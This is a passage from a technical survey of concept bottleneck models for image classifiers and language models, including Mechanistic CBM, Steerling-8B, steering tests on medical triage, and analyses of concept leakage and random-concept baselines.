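A language model's list can include things that no image shows, such as "loud music", and CLIP still gives every image a score for them. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore requires a detector to locate each concept in the image. The detector, Grounding DINO, takes an image and a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase, each with a confidence value. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes exceeds a chosen confidence, and concepts that never get such a box are removed from the list. The concept encoder then learns from these yes-or-no labels as it would from human ones. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

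Srivastava and colleagues also argued that a list of 30 concepts per class is too long for a person to check, and that showing only the top few can mislead. When they kept only the five largest weights for each class on the bird dataset, 49 percent of the label-free model's predictions changed. They proposed comparing models by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, their model reached 73.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the label-free model reached 60.3 percent.

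Part of this advantage may come from a shortcut in the labels. The detector searches an image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "red shoulders" is listed for just one species, only photographs of that species can receive the label, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that the model stayed about as accurate as the original network even when the concepts were random words. For their own comparisons, they made the detector search every image for every concept.

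### Concepts from the network itself

Detectors can filter out concepts that are not visible, but the list may still omit what the task requires. De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a network that already performs the task. Their method, Mechanistic CBM (CBM stands for concept bottleneck model), has five stages:

1. **Extract features.** Train an SAE on the activations that the backbone passes to its final layer. For ImageNet, the SAE has four times as many features as there are activations. For birds the numbers are equal, and for skin lesions the SAE has only a quarter as many, because every feature adds to the cost of the later stages.
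2. **Prune.** Remove features that never activate or do so very rarely. To decide where to stop, run the backbone's original final layer on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{a}$ of the activations $a$, and compute the share of its performance that survives:

$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

   Here $L$ is the original network's loss. Pruning may lower this share by about one percentage point at most.

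3. **Name.** Show GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten images that activate the feature strongly and ten that do not activate it. Highlight the regions responsible for the activation, and choose half of the second group to look similar to the first. GPT-4.1 writes a short description, which must not be a class name. Features with nearly identical descriptions are merged.
4. **Annotate.** For each concept, select up to 500 images that activate the feature and as many that do not, spread across the classes. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each one. It receives the images in grids of 25, together with a grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most.
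5. **Train the bottleneck.** Train a concept layer on these labels, with the backbone fixed, and then a sparse linear label predictor on the concept layer's outputs.

Since each concept has labels for only about 1,000 images, the concept loss skips the missing ones. If $\Omega$ is the set of image-concept pairs with a label, the loss is

$$L_C = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\hat{c}_k^{(i)}, c_k^{(i)}\big)$$

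where BCE is the same binary cross-entropy that ordinary concept bottleneck models use for each concept.

De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer on labels for each feature's name. They could have skipped this step by attaching the names to the values the SAE already provides and training the label predictor on those, but a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature encodes, and is hard to verify. Training on labels for the name itself makes the score follow the name more closely. It also makes the quality of the labels critical, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the bird dataset's noisy human annotations only 69 percent of the time. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74 percent, but would have increased the cost of annotating ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

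The method produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the largest contribution came from "black mask across eyes", followed by "gray body with white underparts".

### Accuracy with five concepts per decision

NEC is a poor measure for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves the whole model at most 15 concepts, although a varied class may need many concepts of which any one image shows only a few. A pineapple, for example, can be peeled or growing in a field. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts per decision instead of per class. The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ on image $i$ is the absolute value of the concept's logit times its weight:

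$$u_{k,r}^{(i)} = \left| z_k^{(i)}\, W_{k,r} \right|$$

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share $\tau$ of the total, averaged over all $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$n_{i,r} = \min\left\{m : \frac{u_{(1)} + \dots + u_{(m)}}{u_{(1)} + \dots + u_{(K)}} \ge \tau\right\}, \qquad \mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,r} n_{i,r}$$

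Here $u_{(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest of the $K$ concepts' contributions to class $r$ on image $i$. Suppose five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 to a class. With $\tau = 0.95$, the explanation must cover 9.5 out of a total of 10. The three largest contributions add up to 9 and the four largest to 9.6, so the count for this decision is 4. With $\tau = 1$, NCC is the same as NEC.

The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5 with $\tau = 0.95$. All models in a column use the same backbone.

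| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM, open-source annotator | 71.4% | 67.3% | 56.8% |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Mechanistic CBM comes within 3 to 7 percentage points of the original network's accuracy and beats the earlier methods on all three datasets. Its lead is largest when explanations are short. Averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30, its accuracy on birds was 74.2 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for VLG-CBM and 71.1 percent for the label-free model. De Santis and colleagues did not run VLG-CBM on ImageNet because searching every image for every concept would have taken about 300 GPU-days.

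Mechanistic CBM also has a stronger annotator, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of taking concepts from the network. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, accuracy on ImageNet fell below the label-free model's. The open-source model wrote more generic names, so more features were merged and only 1,768 concepts remained. On birds and skin lesions, Mechanistic CBM kept its lead even with the weaker annotator. This is better evidence that the source of the concepts matters. The language model's list for skin images also included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which cannot be seen in a photograph of a lesion.

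### Using the features directly

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, had earlier taken the shorter route and used SAE features as the bottleneck. They trained an SAE on the outputs of CLIP's image encoder for a large collection of captioned web images, without using the captions. Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, each feature's direction $v_i$ can be compared with the text encoder's vectors $T(w)$ for the 20,000 most frequent English words. The feature takes the name of the closest word:

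$$\text{name}_i = \arg\max_{w}\, \cos\big(v_i, T(w)\big)$$

The same named features then work for any classification task, and each task requires training only a sparse linear label predictor. On ImageNet, this gave 72.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.3 percent for a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's activations.

In one test, the concepts' names were good enough to guide a correction to a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained the classifier on photographs that always showed land birds on land and water birds on water, then tested it on all four combinations. When they kept only the concepts related to birds, overall accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.4 percent, and accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5 to 71.3 percent.

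But the closest word can be a poor description. In a user study, people found features less coherent when the closest word was a weaker match. The name also depends on the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found two features, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, that were both named after bridges. When they removed that name from the vocabulary, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead, after cities with famous bridges of these kinds.

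The method also needs many concepts per decision. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, its better version reached 48.1 percent on birds and 60.2 percent on ImageNet at an NCC of 5. Its explanation for a melanoma consisted mainly of "magnesium" and "ted". These results come from CLIP backbones, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many SAE features are useful in practice. Their SAE had 65,536 features and took its input from the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They scored each feature's interpretability by how closely its activations matched CLIP's scores for the best-fitting concept name. To score steerability, they showed LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a high value, asked for a one-word description,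 and measured how similar that word was to the feature's name.

Only 19 percent of the features were above average on both scores. The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. Although it was trained on ImageNet, it had no matching feature for 27 to 45 percent of the concepts on two lists written for that dataset.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and added new neurons for the missing concepts. The combined model reconstructs an activation vector $x$ as

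$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in R} f_i v_i + \sum_{j \in T} c_j u_j + b$$

where $R$ is the set of retained features and $T$ contains the five added concepts with the highest scores $c_j$, each with its own direction $u_j$. The retained features stay fixed while three losses train the new neurons. The first penalises reconstruction errors. The second makes the concept scores match CLIP's, using the cubed similarity from the label-free method. The third feeds the reconstruction back through the concept encoder and again compares the scores with CLIP's, so that each direction $u_j$ carries its concept into the reconstruction.

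Averaged over two versions of LLaVA and an image generator, interpretability was 32.1 percent higher and steerability 14.5 percent higher than with an ordinary SAE. Much of this gain comes from discarding weak features, which raises the average without improving the remaining ones. On the first version of LLaVA, average interpretability was 0.154 for the original SAE, 0.238 for the retained features alone and 0.244 for the combined model. The corresponding scores in one of the two steerability tests were 0.198, 0.263 and 0.261. The added neurons were easier to interpret than the retained features but steered LLaVA less well. Their main benefit is that users can choose which concepts they represent.

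### How the original network decided

Mechanistic CBM takes its concepts from a trained network, so its explanations may also describe how that network makes its predictions. There is some evidence of a connection. When the pruned SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the original final layer recovered 98.4 percent of its accuracy on birds and 96.6 percent on ImageNet. The SAE features therefore contain most of the information the original network uses in its last step.

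The explanations come from later, newly trained stages. The concept layer was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so its score for "black mask across eyes" can differ from the SAE feature that inspired the name. The label predictor was trained on the correct classes, not the original network's answers, and the penalty on its weights favours using few concepts per decision. The original network might recognise a species partly by the forest behind it while the new predictor relies on the beak, even if the two are equally accurate.

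Correcting a concept's value has the same limit. In one case, Mechanistic CBM misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. The correction explains the new model's error, but the original network may not have made the same error, or may have made it for another reason.

Discover-then-Name keeps the SAE's features, so its scores cannot diverge from them. But its backbone learned to match images with captions, and the classifier on top is new, so there is no original classification to explain. The steering experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues act on an existing model and show that some features can change what LLaVA answers. But they force a feature to a high value on a blank image, which does not show that LLaVA relies on that feature when it describes an ordinary photograph.

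A more direct test would be to ablate an SAE feature in the original network and check whether its answers change as the named concept predicts. This still wouldn't explain how the feature arises from earlier layers. Circuit methods could trace that, but De Santis and colleagues do not use them and suggest them for future work.

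## Concept bottlenecks in language models

Most of the concept bottleneck models described so far classify images, so each needs only a list of concepts for one task. A language model can write about any subject, so a list covering everything that affects the next word would have to be enormous. Early attempts were limited to small tasks. CB-LLM, which Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues presented in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), used concepts that ChatGPT had proposed for particular datasets. Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts for a collection of news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. Other researchers, working on networks that generate data, added unnamed concepts to cover whatever the named ones leave out.

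Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, also has a second set of unnamed concepts, but its list of named concepts is far longer. It has about 8 billion weights, 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. Unlike most language models, it is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked positions, in any order within each block.

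### Each logit as an exact sum

At each position, a transformer computes a final residual stream $h$, as in other language models. Steerling-8B then rewrites $h$ as three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The score $k_i$, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is the concept's learned direction. The scores $u_j$ and directions $U_j$ do the same for the unnamed concepts. The residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, is whatever remains. Multiplying by the vector $W_y$ for a token $y$ gives its logit:

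$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

One of the named concepts is "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Suppose its score is 0.5 and the dot product of its direction with the vector for "deposit" is 4. The concept then adds 2 to the logit of "deposit", so setting its score to 0 while the other terms stay fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

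The three parts sum exactly to $h$ because the residual is defined as everything the concepts miss. They would do so even if the concept directions were random. The equation is informative only if training makes each score match the concept it is named after and keeps the residual small. Madsen and colleagues tried training a smaller model without a residual, but its language performance was clearly worse, so they kept the residual.

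### Training the scores

The training text comes with concept labels for chunks, which are passages of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk but not at which token. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the scores $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at all masked positions $t$ in the chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

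This is the probability that the concept occurs at least once, if the positions are independent. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The concept loss compares the result with the chunk's label $y_c$ and averages over all $n$ named concepts, using the same binary cross-entropy (BCE) as an image model:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\mathrm{BCE}\big(k_c^{\text{chunk}}, y_c\big)$$

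A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct the part of $h$ that the true named concepts do not explain. A third, the independence loss, discourages the unnamed part from repeating the named one:

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(m-1)}\left\|\Psi^\top \Phi\right\|_F^2$$

The matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ at $m$ masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The loss is zero if no coordinate of $\hat{k}$ correlates with any coordinate of $\hat{u}$. Madsen and colleagues consider this the right test because the logits add the two parts linearly. But the loss does not detect other kinds of dependence. If a named coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an unnamed coordinate is its square, the two have zero correlation even though the first determines the second.

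Concept scores are unreliable early in training, and the language-modelling loss can push them to carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Madsen and colleagues therefore start by computing $\hat{k}$ from the true labels instead of the scores, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. They lower the probability of this substitution from 100 to 50 percent during pretraining, then to zero in a shorter second stage called mid-training, because true labels are not available when the model is used. In a test on a smaller model, lowering the probability to zero during pretraining left language performance unchanged, but the match between concepts and their names stalled near 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.7 when the probability was lowered only to 50 percent.

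### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs produced the concept list and the labels automatically:

1. **Tag.** Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, read 44 million chunks of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. It gave each one about 10 to 15 free-form tags.
2. **Group.** A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was, and about 17,000 failed.
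3. **Name.** Mistral-Small wrote a label and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and short lists of tones, demographic references and safety-related topics brought the total to 33,732.
4. **Annotate.** A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and then labelled all 11 billion chunks of training text.

The resulting labels are noisy. When the annotating model labeled chunks it had not seen in training, Mistral-Small rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

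Madsen and colleagues also asked people whether the names made sense. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ that are most overrepresented in its chunks, as measured by

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested names for the concepts and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged 55 percent of the lists recognisable, 27 percent borderline and 17 percent incoherent. In a second round, eight people rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human-written ones 3.50, and the names of similar concepts 2.72 or less.

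The library's automatic names therefore describe the word lists well, at least where the lists are coherent. But the raters judged words from the labelled text, not the trained model's scores or directions, so the study doesn't show that Steerling-8B's concept scores represent the named concepts.

### What the 8B figures measure

Two of Madsen and colleagues' measures matter most for reading the model's explanations. Concept contribution is the share of a logit's total magnitude that comes from concepts rather than the residual. If $A_{\text{named}}$, $A_{\text{unnamed}}$ and $A_{\text{residual}}$ are the absolute values of the logit's three parts, this share is

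$$\frac{A_{\text{named}} + A_{\text{unnamed}}}{A_{\text{named}} + A_{\text{unnamed}} + A_{\text{residual}}}$$

Concept-name alignment measures whether a concept's direction raises the logits of words that fit the concept. Mistral-Small rates from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name and description match the tokens it promotes most. The table shows how both developed, together with the independence loss. The first column gives the values that Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models to the mid-trained model.

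| Measure | Extrapolated | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept-name alignment | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The concept contribution of 0.876 includes unnamed concepts, so the named ones may explain much less of each prediction. If the named concepts contribute 0.5, the unnamed ones 3 and the residual 0.5, the concept contribution is 3.5/4, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for named concepts. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also combines the two kinds in its figure of over 84 percent. It reports that dropping the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the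 concepts together carry most of the useful information. Dropping the unnamed concepts as well would show how well the model performs with only the named ones.

The formula also counts contributions that don't affect the choice between tokens. If a concept raises every logit equally, it counts towards the score but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The alignment score has a different weakness, because the same language model named the concepts and judged the match. It also tests only which words a concept promotes, while a reader needs to know when the concept is active. The concept loss should measure this, but Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is not very informative because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs also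 reports a more informative figure: 96.2 percent of the time, the model gives a text with a concept's label a higher score for that concept than a text without it.

Madsen and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable because it can be used to answer certain questions about its outputs, but they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A transformer with 32 ordinary layers still computes the concept scores.

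### Scaling

Many researchers expect interpretability to reduce performance, and the reduction might grow with model size. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, each with and without the concept layer. They trained each of these four types at four compute budgets, using models with about 10 million to 5 billion weights.

The fitted curves show no sign that the concept layer raises the loss more as compute increases. The loss fell slightly faster with the concept layer than without it, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to wasted capacity in the smallest models. The concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest model and 4 percent in Steerling-8B, so larger models appear to improve quickly by comparison.

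Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Its validation loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted by the better of two extrapolations. Madsen and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary 8B model trained on the same data, so the bottleneck's exact effect on performance at this size is unknown. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B and 60.0 for Llama 3 8B, two older models that used more compute.

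The interpretability measures also improved with compute in both kinds of model. Larger models detected concepts better and separated named concepts from unnamed ones more cleanly, while alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text. Within Steerling-8B's pretraining run, however, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third, when the model relied more on its own concept scores and more of its input was masked.

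### Steering by concept

If a model's outputs depend on named concepts, changing a concept should change the output. Guide Labs suppresses a concept by removing its contribution, and amplifies one by adding its direction to the residual stream in several layers at the positions that are still masked.

At the end of pretraining, steering worked poorly for many concepts. About a third of the less frequent ones never became active at any strength, because the model had not been trained with steering. Madsen and colleagues then added four short phases of training with steering to mid-training. On scales from 0 to 2, the average presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. When the pretrained model was instead given a description of the concept in the prompt, it scored 0.91 for concept presence and 1.59 for text quality, so steering produced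 more of the concept but worse text.

These tests measure whether a text discusses a subject. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether steering can correct a mistaken judgement. They asked Steerling-8B whether each of 400 medical cases contained a hazard that required action. One physician had written half of the cases, and the other half were real, anonymized patient messages. A panel of three physicians had identified 144 hazards. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

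The steering results cover the 132 physician-written cases that contain a hazard. The model had detected the hazard in 47 of them and missed it in 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues selected the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between detected and missed hazards in the other cases. They then held these concepts' scores constant while the model generated its answer.

| Change to concept scores | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
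|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Steering the hazard concepts did more harm than good and was no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues also set the hazard concepts to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each value broke at least as many detections as it fixed.

The study is good evidence that this way of steering did not help, but weaker evidence about concept bottlenecks in general. The figures of 17 and 25 come from suppressing the hazard concepts, while the natural correction would be to strengthen signs of danger. The highest setting, 1, was twice the highest score these concepts reached without steering, so the model may have responded abnormally. The "high but normal" setting, the 95th percentile of the scores in detected cases, avoided both problems but still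 failed. None of the settings used Guide Labs' method of adding a direction in several layers.

A more serious problem is that the unsteered model could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the release was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also describe the model's concept library as medical, but only about 8 percent of its concepts concern medicine.

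The random control suggests that much of the change was noise. Most concepts have scores very close to zero, so setting random ones to zero should do almost nothing, yet it turned 29 of the 47 correct detections into misses. If a second run detected 36 percent of the hazards regardless of the first run's answers, it would detect about 30 that the first run missed and miss about 30 that the first run detected, which is close to what happened. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and even a slight change to a model can make sampling produce a different text. Repeating the test without changing any concept would have shown how many answers vary anyway.

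Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to low concept scores, 99.92 percent of which were below 0.01. They conclude that the named concepts contribute very little to the model's computation. But about 27 concepts per case had higher scores, and the design allows only 32 named concepts to contribute at each position, so low scores for the rest are normal. The size of a contribution also depends on the concept's direction.

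The study also tested methods without a concept bottleneck on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering SAE features changed no answers. At the highest strength, adding the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 misses but turned 4 of 65 detections into misses. A probe on Qwen's activations ranked a hazard above a harmless case 98.2 percent of the time, which Basu and colleagues take as near-perfect internal knowledge. Part of that score may come from recognising the source of a text. A physician invented 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 83 percent on the same measure.

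Madsen and colleagues' later paper does not address the triage results. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), published in the same month as the study, presents suppressing concepts as a way to fix harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives. Removing a subject from a text is easier than recognising an emergency, so the Guide Labs paper does not answer the study. Guide Labs has since trained a version of its model that follows instructions, which would allow a fairer test.

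### Does training for interpretability make a model interpretable?

One objection to this approach is that the losses reward concept scores that match the labels, and a network could learn to produce such scores while the computation that determines its output takes place elsewhere. Readers might then trust the explanations more as the scores improve, even though the explanations leave out the real reasons for the output.

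Madsen and colleagues reply that explaining an ordinary network after training is no safer, because nothing in its training makes the explanation match what the network uses. Two equally accurate networks can also yield contradictory explanations. With a fixed concept library, every training run uses the same named variables and calculates their contributions in the same way. This makes explanations easier to compare, although two runs could still compute the score for the same concept differently.

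Steerling-8B's additive design avoids a problem with probes, which can detect concepts that the network does not use. Every concept score contributes directly to the logits, and its effect on them is known exactly. The scores are therefore a causally faithful explanation of the last step, but their effect on a longer text is harder to predict because each new token changes the input to all 32 layers.

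The design does not ensure that the named concepts account for much of the prediction. The unnamed concepts and the residual form a side channel that could account for most of it while the equation stays exact. The design also does not ensure semantic faithfulness, since a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after.

Even an accurately named concept may describe the output rather than the reason for it, because the concept layer comes after the entire transformer, which may already have determined the next word. Suppose earlier layers determine that the word will be "landlord", and the tenancy concept becomes active only because it helps to raise that word's logit. Lowering the concept's score would reduce the logit exactly as predicted, but the explanation would leave out why the model produced the word. To find that out, researchers would have to trace the circuits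 beneath the concept layer.

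## When a concept score carries more than its label says

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information that its label leaves out. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common bird species, A and B, which both have yellow crowns. For "yellow crown", the concept encoder outputs 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.7 for every bird of species B. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct. The label predictor uses a threshold of 0.8 to separate the species and gets every bird right, although crown colour cannot distinguish them. If a user confirms that the crowns are yellow and overwrites both scores with 1, the label predictor assigns every bird to species A, and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

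Joint training can produce this kind of leakage because the concept loss penalizes it only slightly. The loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for a score of 0.7, a small increase that a better species prediction can outweigh. Leakage is also more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the score for tumour grade may come to encode that too. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

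### Leakage about the answer and between concepts

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a score contains more information about the answer than the true concept value does, as in the yellow-crown example. In interconcept leakage, a score contains more information about another concept than the true value of its own concept does. This would happen if the score for "yellow crown" were higher for birds with striped wings, even though the two features were unrelated in the data.

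The measures for both kinds use mutual information, $I$, or how much one quantity reveals about another. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\{0,\ I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\}$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ the true value, $y$ the answer and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the answer. With two equally common species, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true value of "yellow crown" is the same for both species, so it provides 0 bits of information about the answer, while the score provides 1 bit. The concept's CTL is therefore $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the maximum.

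A model can have a low CTL without using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* reports an average CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which scores so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. CTL also measures each concept score separately, so it misses information about the label that only a combination of scores reveals.

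*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. For the yellow crowns, that is 100 minus 50, or 50 percentage points. It doesn't detect leakage in any model whose accuracy is below that maximum.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in models that grade knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single score therefore carried nearly all the information the joint model had about the grade. Sequential models, whose encoders are not trained on the grade, also had lower errors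 than the true-value predictor for nine of the ten concepts, though by at most 0.09. A continuous score can evidently contain some extra information even when training doesn't reward leakage.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) tested models on naming an object's shape, a task the concepts could not solve because they described other properties of the picture. Models that passed on little besides the concepts reached about 25 percent accuracy, while a standard concept bottleneck model reached 99.9 percent. The standard model's concept scores also contained some information about the object's vertical position, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the task.

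### High accuracy with random concepts

Leaked information can raise accuracy, so an accurate model may have meaningless concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors of a post-hoc bottleneck with random directions and trained only a linear label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with the same number of named concepts, taken from a labelled dataset, a database of facts or GPT-3, were only marginally more accurate. Results were similar on a bird dataset and two others.

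The label predictor can succeed because random scores preserve the information in the original activations. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless scores, $s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $s_2 = a_1 + a_2$. Then $a_1 = s_1 - s_2$ and $a_2 = 2s_2 - s_1$. If the original classifier computes $3a_1 - a_2$, a label predictor can compute the same number as $4s_1 - 5s_2$.

Schmalwasser and colleagues generalise this to networks with many more activations than scores. They assume that the activations $a$ lie in a subspace with only $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are the subspace's axes and $z$ holds $m$ coordinates. A random matrix $P$ turns the activations into $K$ scores, $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $\sigma$ is an invertible function. If $K$ is at least $m$, the activations are almost certainly recoverable:

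$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by $PU$. A label predictor that applies the original classifier to the result gives exactly the original answers. Real activations may instead lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. The number of random scores then has to grow in proportion to the surface's number of dimensions, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The label predictor may also have to be nonlinear.

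The named concepts in published models may still be meaningful, but we can't use accuracy to distinguish them from random directions, at least when the bottleneck is large.

### Concept scores that are simply wrong

A score can also fail to track its concept at all, as when Schmalwasser and colleagues applied concepts learned from abstract patterns to pictures of simple objects. They compared each model's trained label predictor with a fixed rule that names the object correctly if the concept scores are right. Unlike the trained predictor, the fixed rule cannot adapt to wrong scores, so low accuracy shows that the scores are wrong. Guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time.

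| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, a quarter of the labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
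| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor is nearly perfect in every row. Concept accuracy can also mislead. It is 85 percent in the last row, even though the fixed rule hardly beats guessing there. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that rarely detects any can still be right about most of them.

The abstract patterns are an example of covariate shift: the concepts mean the same in both sets of pictures, but the pictures look different. To estimate this risk without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence between the sets is

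$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Across pairs of the picture sets, the correlation between the divergence and the increase in concept errors was above 0.9.

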